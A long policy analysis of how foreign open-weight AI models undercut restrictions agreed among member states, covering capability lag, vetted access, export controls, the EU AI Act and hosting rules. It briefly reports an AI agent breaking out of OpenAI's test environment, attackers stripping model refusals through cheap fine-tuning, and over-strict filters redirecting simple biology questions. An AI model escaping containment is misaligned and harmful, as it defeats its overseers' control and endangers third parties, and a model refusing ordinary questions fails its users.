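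In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and many other companies published a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that people should test whether openness helps defenders more than attackers instead of assuming it. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic competes with them. Amodei's caution seems justified for the kind of attack that ARTEX automates. The New York Times reported that such tools flood targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws. A model can help a defender find those flaws, but somebody still has to install the patches.

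### How much harm do published weights add?

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. For a Chinese open-weight model, those tools include closed models, earlier open-weight models and ordinary hacking software. If a group uses DeepSeek for an attack it would have carried out just as well with Claude, the attack adds nothing to DeepSeek's marginal risk, however much damage it does.

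By this measure, the known cases suggest that Chinese models add modestly to what attackers can do. Attackers have alternatives, since they have used Claude successfully and can reach other closed models with stolen keys. But the FBI found that they mostly choose Chinese models, which suggests those models give them some advantage. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Chinese hackers also want Western models but find their guardrails much harder to get past. The main advantages appear to be lower costs and fewer obstacles, which let a small group attack more targets.

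Soon after K3's release, Semafor argued that Chinese open models did not yet appear capable of much damage, though they could be later. The K3 results gave that view some support, but it came before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights and before the Vapor Panda campaign. Google's Rohit Nambiar made a narrower argument that has held up better. He called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools, and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in control. The human operator in the Greek case and the failed attempts in Unit 42's case are consistent with that, though attackers who need a human operator can still read a government's email.

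The evidence may also lag behind the danger, because investigators mostly learn which model an attacker used when the attacker makes a mistake. Vapor Panda exposed its server, as did all four groups in CrowdStrike's earlier study, and Amazon's records came from agents that connected to Amazon's decoys. A careful group with its own hardware would leave the traces of an ordinary intrusion, and investigators might never connect the attack to a Chinese model. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in part of October, though better detection could explain some of the increase.

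Remler argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, however far they trail American ones. A model that can run a hacking campaign on its own is dangerous even if a better one exists. This is a sensible way to decide which models deserve attention, but it doesn't show how much harm a restriction would prevent, because that depends on what attackers would use instead.

Comparing each release only with the tools already available also has a weakness. Older weights stay in circulation, so each new model may add little to what attackers already have, even though a series of releases adds a great deal. The marginal risk of the same Chinese weights would also rise if member states made closed models harder to misuse, because attackers would have fewer substitutes.

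## Which rules agreed among member states would fail?

A rule that works by keeping a capability away from people fails once they can download the same capability from a Chinese developer. A rule on how companies handle their own models is much less vulnerable, because the release of a Chinese model doesn't change what happens inside an American laboratory. An agreement without China would probably contain both kinds of rule, so a single verdict on the whole agreement would be misleading.

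The closest existing example of restricted access is Anthropic's vetting of users for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI likewise reserves the strongest hacking features of GPT-6 Astra for approved users. Both companies set these limits themselves.

### How long vetted access lasts

Suppose members require developers to keep a dangerous capability to vetted users for D months after it first appears in a closed model, and a downloadable model matches it after L months. The rule then restricts the capability for T months, where

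T = min(D, L),

the shorter of the two. If the rule has no end date, T is simply L.

| Lag (L) | 3-month rule | 6-month rule | 12-month rule | Rule with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 months | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

If Chinese open-weight models are four months behind, members gain nothing by extending a six-month rule to a year. They gain two more months if the lag is eight months, and six if it is twelve. Most recent estimates put the lag between four and eight months, so twelve is optimistic.

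In less than five months, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, so a one-year restriction on that skill would have stopped working before it expired. A restriction on long network attacks would still have been working in early December, after almost eight months, because nobody had shown that a downloadable model could match Mythos Preview at them. Access rules would therefore work better if they named capabilities instead of models.

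A rule on exploit building at the level of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, would also still have held in early December, because Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Astra in Moonshot's own tests. But Moonshot went from K3 to K3.1 Pro in only about three months, so the rule might not hold for long.

Nobody knows the lag L in advance, so a rule can be expected to protect for less time than the average lag suggests. Suppose L is equally likely to be 4 or 12 months. The average is 8, but an eight-month rule would hold for 4 months in the first case and 8 in the second, or 6 on average. If the lag is 12 months, the 4 months beyond the rule's length add no protection, so they don't make up for the 4 months lost when the lag is short.

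L also depends on who is bound. When Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview on its own, an unbound rival could be another American company. If OpenAI had sold the hacking ability of GPT-5.5, which appeared in the same month, to anyone who asked, Anthropic's restraint would have achieved very little. A common rule binds all the companies closest to the frontier and leaves only the Chinese ones unbound, and those are several months behind. Binding the leading companies together is the main thing a regime adds to voluntary restraint, and it doesn't require China's participation.

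*The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a newsletter essay, argues that vetted access to Mythos depends on Anthropic's lead over the best open-weight model and on informal pressure from the White House, with no statute behind it. An agreement among member states could supply the statute but could not guarantee that Anthropic keeps its lead.

### What defenders could do with the time

No one seems to have measured how much defenders with access to the strongest closed models could do in four, eight or twelve months, so any estimate is a matter of judgement.

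Four months is probably enough for a large software company with vetted access to search its main products for flaws, fix the worst ones and send out updates, but many customers would not have installed them by then. In eight months, banks, hospitals and utilities could install the updates, replace old passwords and keys, and use the restricted model to attack their own networks before somebody else does. Twelve months would take most organisations through a full budget cycle, so they could also replace some equipment that no longer receives updates.

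All of this assumes that the right people have access. Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026) reports that a growing number of financial firms were gaining access to Mythos in June 2026. In the same article, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, estimated that open models were perhaps only five to seven months behind frontier models. A bank that gained access in June had it for less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

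It also assumes that defenders act. The Greek government body that Vapor Panda broke into had probably left its keys unchanged for four years, so a longer lag would not have helped it. AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has urged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. Organisations can start on basic security without access to Mythos.

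### When a lead stops protecting anyone

The delay model treats every capability alike, but members mainly care about the level, H, at which a model makes serious harm possible. If closed models reach H in January and the lag is four months, downloadable models reach it in May. Before May, weaker downloadable models matter little to members, at least for that harm. After May, anyone with a copy or a rented server can attempt the harm, even if closed models are far more capable by then.

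OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, shows what such levels might look like. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

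Remler argues that officials who judge Chinese models by their rank become complacent when the American lead widens and lose heart when it shrinks. Judging the models against fixed thresholds avoids both mistakes. A government that knew a downloadable model was still well below the biological threshold would not need to panic just because the lag had shrunk from seven months to four, and if the model was above the threshold, even a lag of a year would not be reassuring.

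Past the threshold, members' lead still has some value against hacking, because a defender with a better model can find and fix the flaws that an attacker's weaker model would find. The lead helps much less against a biological attack. A stronger closed model might speed up vaccine design, but it doesn't make anyone immune to a pathogen that somebody has already released. The lead should therefore protect members for longer against hacking than against a biological attack.

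Access rules agreed among member states would already fail to prevent some harms. The open-weight model Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks when somebody gives it initial access, so no access rule among members can keep that ability from criminals. Restricting closed models of the same ability would inconvenience their customers and protect almost nobody.

### Required filters and monitoring

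An agreement could require every company that serves a capable model to screen requests, monitor accounts and ban abusers. A criminal who wants help that Kimi K3 can give could avoid these safeguards by downloading K3 and running it privately. The safeguards would still hinder criminals who need help that no downloadable model can give.

Some attackers use closed models even when they have a choice, as the four groups that relied mostly on Claude did. Monitoring can catch such attackers and show investigators what they are trying to do. The rule would stop working against careful offenders first, but would keep some value against the rest.

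Overly strict filters would drive honest users away faster. Semafor reports that Anthropic's Fable model moves users to a less powerful model even when they ask simple biology questions. Honest users who switch to a private copy of a model, as Hugging Face's investigators did, also leave the monitored system. A regime that required filters to block material any downloadable model will explain would lose sight of more of these users and gain little security.

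Foreign releases can also weaken safeguards through the companies' own policies. Under the Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. OpenAI then has to meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
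2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The company gave a shorter version of the same commitment in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

An open-weight rival makes the third condition very easy to meet. Users can switch off any filter that comes with downloaded weights, so almost any filter on OpenAI's servers would be more protective. The first condition is then the main constraint, and it becomes easier to meet as downloadable models improve. If anyone can get the dangerous help from a Chinese model, OpenAI can argue that offering the same help adds little. The argument may be correct for any one release, but several companies could use it in turn, each citing the previous company's release.

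OpenAI can take rivals into account without invoking the formal clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A strong Chinese release could therefore affect an ordinary launch decision.

A binding rule among members would take this discretion away from the companies. It would also expose them to the competition that the clause anticipates, so they would probably ask for an exception. Members could grant one only after a public body such as AISI or CAISI had confirmed that a downloadable model matched the capability. Companies would then no longer decide for themselves whether a rival had made their safeguards unnecessary.

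### Testing before release

The United States already has a voluntary framework for testing models before release, created under an executive order that President Trump signed on 3 June 2026. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework, as officials presented it to companies in August, covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The government would have 30 days to review a model. The framework excluded open models and explicitly placed no restrictions on them after release.

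Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a Washington lobbying firm, said the Trump administration's AI framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A source told Axios that companies take part because they want to be on good terms with the US government, and "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. That could bring in American publishers, but Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, would still be free to ignore it.

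Testing can therefore block the release of only members' own models, but it is still useful as a warning. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, argued in 2024 that the capabilities of closed models are good indicators of what open-weight models will later be able to do. It recommended audits especially for closed models ahead of the best open ones. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave such a warning about four months before GLM-5.3 arrived. Foreign open weights make this testing more valuable, because the results show what criminals may soon be able to download.

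Members can also test Chinese models after publication without anyone's permission, but doing so quickly is difficult. According to Remler, the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, weeks or months late. Remler wants them published within 72 hours of a model's release. The joint British and American assessment of K3 was faster than the earlier ones.

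A review period can shorten the time defenders have to prepare if they must wait along with everyone else. Suppose a closed model is ready on 1 April and a Chinese developer, working independently, will release an equally capable open-weight model on 1 August. If the government reviews the closed model for 30 days without giving outsiders access, defenders have three months to prepare instead of four. If vetted defenders get access during the review, they lose no time. As of August, it was still unclear which "trusted partners" would receive early access under the American framework, or whether foreign governments would qualify.

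Because the framework covers only closed models, it could either help or hurt companies that release open ones. Companies trying to catch up face fewer obstacles if nobody reviews their open models, but customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved", as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported. Whichever effect is stronger would also apply to Chinese publishers.

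### A ban on publishing strong weights

Members could forbid their own developers to publish the weights of highly capable models. If the ban covered models weaker than the best Chinese open-weight model, it would not keep their capabilities from anyone. Users who would have chosen an American model, whose developer members can regulate, would use Kimi or GLM instead.

ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories to the July 2026 industry letter on open weights. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, ties American leadership to "a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector". Its argument is strongest against a ban on open-weight models weaker than China's, because such a ban would gain the members nothing.

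Members need a ban on publishing models stronger than any foreign model available for download, to stop their own developers from shortening the lag. If an American company had published a model equal to Mythos Preview in May 2026, L would have been one month, and a rule on vetted access would have been nearly worthless by June. The ban's threshold has to stay above the strongest downloadable foreign model and rise as stronger ones are released.

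The US government once wrote a moving threshold of this sort into law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Its export controls on model weights were meant to keep the most capable closed models from people who might use them for weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance.

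According to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the control applied to weights trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad. It could expect approval for 18 listed destinations, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan, and refusal elsewhere.

Published weights were exempt. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" their publication. The control on closed weights also depended on the open ones. ArentFox Schiff explains that a closed model escaped control if its training had taken fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model. If C is the number of operations behind that published model, the effective threshold was

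max(10²⁶, C).

If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for closed models would have tripled. BIS also let companies build on published weights without bringing the derivative under the control, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the original model, whichever was higher. In this example, a company could have used up to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations for additional training.

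BIS even extended the same control to model weights produced abroad in a facility that used certain American-controlled chips. A Chinese developer might have needed an American licence to export such weights, but would have needed none if it had published them.

The moving threshold followed sensibly from the exemption, because a licence requirement for a closed model protects nothing if foreigners can download an equally capable open one. But the threshold depended on the computing used to train a model rather than on the model's ability. A Chinese developer that trained efficiently could match a controlled American model without raising the threshold, and one that wasted computing on a weak model could raise it for no good reason. A regime that copied the idea would do better to base its threshold on test results.

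The control covered few models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, and calls the control largely symbolic because of its exemptions. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* cites a BIS estimate that fewer than five models were above the threshold. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, would formally rescind it and would later issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule is therefore an example of how a government can include open weights in a control, but it does not show how well such a control works.

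### Limits on training

An agreement could cap the computing used in a training run, or require a licence for runs above some size. Such a cap would slow developers in member states, while Chinese developers could keep training. If members stopped at their current level and Chinese progress continued at the same pace, a four-month lag would disappear in four months. After a year, Chinese models would be about eight months ahead, and some would be available for download.

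That calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American models. It may depend on them a good deal if developers train on the outputs of closed models (distillation) or copy published methods. Chinese developers would then slow down as they ran out of things to copy, and the lag would close more gradually. The evidence on distillation is too disputed to estimate how much more gradually.

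A cap on training that left out China would undermine the other rules. Vetted access, filters and a moving ban on publication work only on capabilities that members have and Chinese publishers lack, and a cap would shrink members' lead. The cap would still reduce the number of dangerous training runs, which would matter a great deal if the main fear were an accident during training rather than misuse by outsiders.

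Limits on Chinese access to computing, by contrast, aim to lengthen the lag. The guidelines for approved data-centre operators in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) show one way members might do this. Without permission, an operator could not train a controlled model outside the 18 listed destinations, or rent out computing for that purpose to a company based outside them. Operators could fine-tune a controlled model using up to a quarter of the computing used in its original training. Ordinary use of models through a service remained unrestricted.

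The listed destinations include Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make most of the world's advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Members could therefore have real influence over the largest training runs, but they would have much less over the smaller runs that follow, such as the post-training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. A chip shortage might delay Z.ai's next base model without preventing the company from greatly improving its models' hacking ability.

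### What developers do with their own models

Rules on internal use cover how a company contains, monitors and protects models it has not released. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when an AI agent broke out of OpenAI's test environment. Stronger containment could have prevented it, regardless of what Moonshot or DeepSeek had published by then.

OpenAI already accepts some duties of this kind. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful action that nobody asked for, before the company widely deploys a model with High cyber capability internally. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development and has promised to halt development until it has specified them. The clause that lets OpenAI respond to a rival's release would be hard to justify here, because a Chinese model without safeguards doesn't make it any safer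 for OpenAI's own agents to operate on the company's network.

Protecting weights against theft matters more when China is outside the agreement. If a foreign government stole the weights of Mythos Preview, L would fall to zero for that government, and for everyone else if it published them. BIS's guidelines required operators to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those devices. They also required extra protection wherever a thief could extract the weights within six months. At a steady rate of about 100 kilobytes per second, a thief could extract a file the size of Kimi K3, 1.56 terabytes, in that time.

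Limits on using AI for research are the exception. If members restricted how much a company could use its models to design better ones, its progress would slow, and the lead over China would shrink as it would under a cap on training.

### The case for and against a partial regime

The best argument for an agreement without China is that it would control the newest capabilities when defenders know least about them. A common rule would stop American and European companies from undercutting one another, and defenders would learn from testing what was coming. Each new generation of closed models would give the members another delay of several months, which controls on computing might lengthen. Rules on containment and theft would work fully.

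The best argument against such an agreement is that it would only briefly delay the harms that make people want one. If one biological attack could kill thousands, postponing the necessary tool from January to May matters little. Members would lose customers and slow their research for as long as the rules lasted, while Chinese publishers could end the protection on any day without breaking a promise. Semafor concluded that enforcing a ban on Chinese models would be futile and that countries should prepare for powerful models without guardrails.

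For hacking, the argument for delaying unrestricted models seems stronger than the argument against. Defenders can use a few months with the better model to fix flaws, and the fixes last after attackers catch up. But the delay only helps countries that also prepare for unrestricted models. For biological weapons, the argument against delay is stronger, because defenders can do less with an extra four months. An agreement without China would need some other way to keep biological weapons capability out of published weights before a Chinese model reached the threshold.

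| Rule | Effect of foreign open weights | What the rule can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access to dangerous capabilities | Weaken it: the restriction ends when a downloadable model catches up | Give defenders a head start, recently four to eight months |
| Filters and monitoring on members' services | Void it for tasks that a downloadable model does well enough | Guard newer capabilities and catch careless offenders |
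| Testing before release | Leave it standing for members' models, with no power to block Chinese ones | Warn what may soon be downloadable |
| Ban on members publishing strong weights | Void it below the level of the best foreign download | Stop members from shortening the lag themselves |
| Limits on members' training | Weaken it more the longer it lasts | Reduce accidents in training, at the cost of the lead |
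| Rules on developers' internal use | Leave it standing, except for limits that slow research | Contain unreleased models and protect weights from theft |

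## Can member states keep foreign weights out?

A government can act quickly against a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes the episode and argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

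Nobody could switch off Kimi K3 in the same way. But member states have power over the domestic agencies and firms that use Chinese models, the providers that sell those models in their markets, and the companies that host them. They can also leave the weights unrestricted and fund rival models or better defences.

### Bans on use

By early December 2026, the main American ban covered one developer, DeepSeek, and one group of users, the federal government's civilian agencies. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order on 24 July under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and his department published it in October. Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools built on them, and may not buy new ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. They could ask for an exception within 60 days.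 The order does not cover national security systems or, according to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, privately owned computers.

Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which stores data in China and collects personal information at sign-up, so they do not apply to weights running on an agency's own server. But the department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. Several agencies and states, including the Navy and New York, had already banned DeepSeek from government devices.

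The order names only DeepSeek, so it does not cover other Chinese models. Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China proposed going much further in a joint report. Their Republican chairmen want to bar all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on such models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These are recommendations, and Democrats will control both chambers from January.

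The Trump administration has considered milder steps. In November, Reuters reported that officials were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). As of early December, neither Congress nor the administration appears to have adopted a general ban on private use of Chinese models.

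Officials have also considered the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. Listing a Chinese laboratory doesn't seem to block American access to its open weights, although ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says it would effectively block access to the laboratory's technology. Z.ai is already listed under its former name, Zhipu, yet Hugging Face still ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The list mainly restricts what Americans sell to a company, so it can make chips harder for a developer to buy but doesn't remove the developer's models from American computers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) noted that the department had listed no company over distillation by mid-October.

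Financial sanctions would have similar limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States could sanction Chinese companies guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. But Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer for the models they used, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). With no payments to block, sanctions would work mainly by deterring American companies from hosting the developer's models.

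A ban can change which models agencies and law-abiding companies use, but it does very little to stop criminals who are already breaking the law by hacking.

### The EU's market rules

The EU's AI Act regulates the sale and supply of AI models in the EU, including by companies based elsewhere. Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

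Under certain conditions, a provider that releases a model under an open licence is exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm. The provider then has to test the model against deliberate misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack, whether or not it publishes the weights.

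The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of the computing used in pre-training is

6 × active parameters × training tokens,

because each parameter needs about two operations to process a token and four to work out how to adjust it. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The later training stages also count and could push it over. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities, so a provider cannot rely on staying just below the number.

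Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also order a provider to take a model off the market, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have extra time to comply.

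The office sent its first requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that several Chinese companies were among the recipients, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported, but the Commission has not named them.

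A request for information doesn't mean that the Commission has found a violation. As of early December, it does not appear to have fined a Chinese provider or ordered a Chinese model off the market. The AI Office also has few people for enforcement. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

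The Commission has more leverage over some Chinese developers than others. A fine could hurt Alibaba's large European business, while a startup that only posts files online has much less to lose. A publisher could also exclude European users in its licence, but they could still download the file.

Mondaq reports that the AI Office, in its safety requests, asked companies how they monitor the use of their models once they are on the market. This question is especially awkward for an open-weight publisher such as Moonshot, which can monitor its own service but not copies of its models. Others could also remove required safeguards after a release that fully complied with the rules. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees say that about $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6%.

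The Act can make a provider test a model and report the results, which helps European companies choose a supplier. A withdrawal order could end official sales and support, but it could not retrieve weights that have already been downloaded.

### Hosting sites, clouds and inference services

Most people get Chinese weights or access to the models through third-party companies, many of them in member states. A regime could require download sites such as Hugging Face to remove models above some level of dangerous capability. It could require inference services, which run the models and sell access to them, to check customers' identity, filter requests and report attacks. It could also require clouds that rent out bare GPUs to verify who is renting large clusters.

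Such duties would affect the largest models most. Kimi K3 needs at least ten data-centre GPUs, so most people who want to use it have to rent computing power. An attacker would have to find a host outside the regime, steal an account or buy the hardware. GLM-5.2 needs only three such GPUs, and tracking every rental of that size would burden a very large number of ordinary customers.

A cloud company can't tell from the rental alone what its customer is running. Requiring it to inspect customers' machines would remove the privacy that makes hospitals and ministries want to run their own copies. A narrower rule could cover only companies that sell access to the models, since they already process the requests.

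Removing a model from a download site does not affect the copies people already have, and other sites can host the same file. Members can't order a removal from Alibaba's ModelScope, which is in China, and a file-sharing network may have no operator who could be given an order.

Derivatives are harder to find than exact copies. A host can recognise an exact copy by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Fine-tuning changes many weights, and rounding them to 4 bits changes nearly all of them. The person who uploads the result can also choose a new name and leave the field for the original model blank.

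*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash uses hashes to make sure that nobody has altered the files it runs. This works because DoorDash wants the genuine file. A hash can't catch somebody who alters a file to hide its origin.

Investigators can sometimes identify a derivative by other means. The public learned that Anysphere had built Cursor's Composer 2 on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer worked it out. Configuration files revealed that Rakuten had built its model on a DeepSeek one. But somebody has to look for this evidence, and anyone who wants to conceal a model's origin can make it much harder to find.

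*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the House committees' proposals for a provenance standard, which would record where a model came from, and an AI bill of materials, which would list the models and other components inside a product. Both would help a bank or government department that wants to know what it is buying, and a company that lied about its components would risk losing contracts. But a criminal selling a hacking service would have no reason to report its components truthfully.

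Cloud providers can also help member states slow Chinese developers. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress was also considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. These measures could delay the next release, but they don't affect weights that are already public.

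### Building substitutes

The ATOM Project urges the United States to invest in strong open models of its own. Companies now choose Chinese models partly because American alternatives are weaker. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. American models can also cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when accessed through an API.

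The committees therefore propose a national open-weight initiative. The government would give qualified developers computing power and shared testing facilities, and federal agencies would provide steady demand by buying the resulting models. Developers would also get lawful access to frontier models for training. Uren, who writes about security policy, supports the plan and argues that efforts to hold back Chinese laboratories have not worked as well as Washington hoped. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to object to letting others train on their models' outputs. Virkkunen similarly wants European models so that Europe does not depend on China or the United States.

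Good substitutes for Chinese models would make a ban cheaper for companies, and could make it unnecessary. They would also protect firms against a change in policy by China, which proposed export limits on advanced AI in October. Member states would be able to inspect the substitutes' training data and hold their developers responsible for known faults.

None of this would keep a dangerous model from criminals, who could still use the Chinese weights. The substitute might help them, since an American open model that was better at hacking than the strongest Chinese one would shorten the lag. Training the substitute on the outputs of closed models could give it that ability unless its developers left out the relevant material.

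Members could reduce this problem by funding models that are strong in ordinary coding, languages and office work but no better at dangerous tasks than the best foreign model available for download. Keeping attack skills out of a good coding model is difficult, as Moonshot's partial success with K3.1 Pro suggests. But most companies need a reliable, cheap model more than one that can build exploits.

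### Preparing for models that members cannot control

Semafor recommends preparation instead of a ban. Unlike any form of restriction, preparation works even when defenders don't know which model the attacker used, who made it or where it is running. Repairing a flaw stops attacks that rely on it, whether they come from a private copy of GLM-5.3 or a stolen Claude account.

A regime could organise some of this work. Members could test each new model, share the flaws it finds, and give vetted defenders in every member state early access to the strongest closed models. They could also pay for repairs to widely used free software whose volunteer maintainers can't keep up with the reports. The House committees also recommend sharing more information about threats.

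A regime that required strict filters on closed models would need a way to approve investigators quickly when an attack happens. Otherwise, they would turn to Chinese open-weight models, as Hugging Face did.

The same approach is harder for biological weapons, but an attacker still needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and refuse to make dangerous sequences, and hospitals can get better at spotting unusual outbreaks. These measures don't depend on controlling a model, though a capable group might find a supplier that doesn't check.

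Preparation costs money every year, and much of the burden falls on organisations that have long neglected security. It cannot prevent every attack, but it remains useful when another Chinese developer publishes its model weights.

### The dispute in the American industry

American companies disagree about how far to restrict open models, and whether a company publishes its weights does not fully predict its position. Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir also backed the open letter of 24 July against broad restrictions. The letter called for the government to treat legitimate distillation as a normal engineering method, with legal and commercial measures aimed specifically at unlawful copying. Three days later Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. According to Business Standard, Google and OpenAI supported the letter's policy position but did not join the alliance.

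OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the government to consider restricting releases of open models that involved unauthorised distillation. Anthropic alleged that about 25,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Alibaba exchanged 28.8 million messages with Claude over six weeks. Alibaba denies this. The research firm IDC warned against treating an open model's strong performance as proof of copying, because closed companies could then claim ownership of general technical progress. Strong performance alone is weak evidence of copying, but records of fraudulent accounts would be much stronger.

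Amodei says that Anthropic has never called for a ban on all open-weight models. He wants stronger controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. But Moonshot could ignore an American testing requirement as easily as it can ignore the voluntary framework, unless the requirement also applied to the American companies that host its models.

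The two sides are partly arguing about different people. The letter's signatories are mostly defending lawful developers who want a cheap model they can adapt. On misuse, Amodei is worried about attackers who will not ask permission. A law could severely restrict the developers while leaving the attackers almost unaffected.

### What a ban would cost

Airbnb uses customised Qwen models on American providers' servers. One assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told the House committees that closed models offered less flexibility, but it also says most of its AI work runs on American models.

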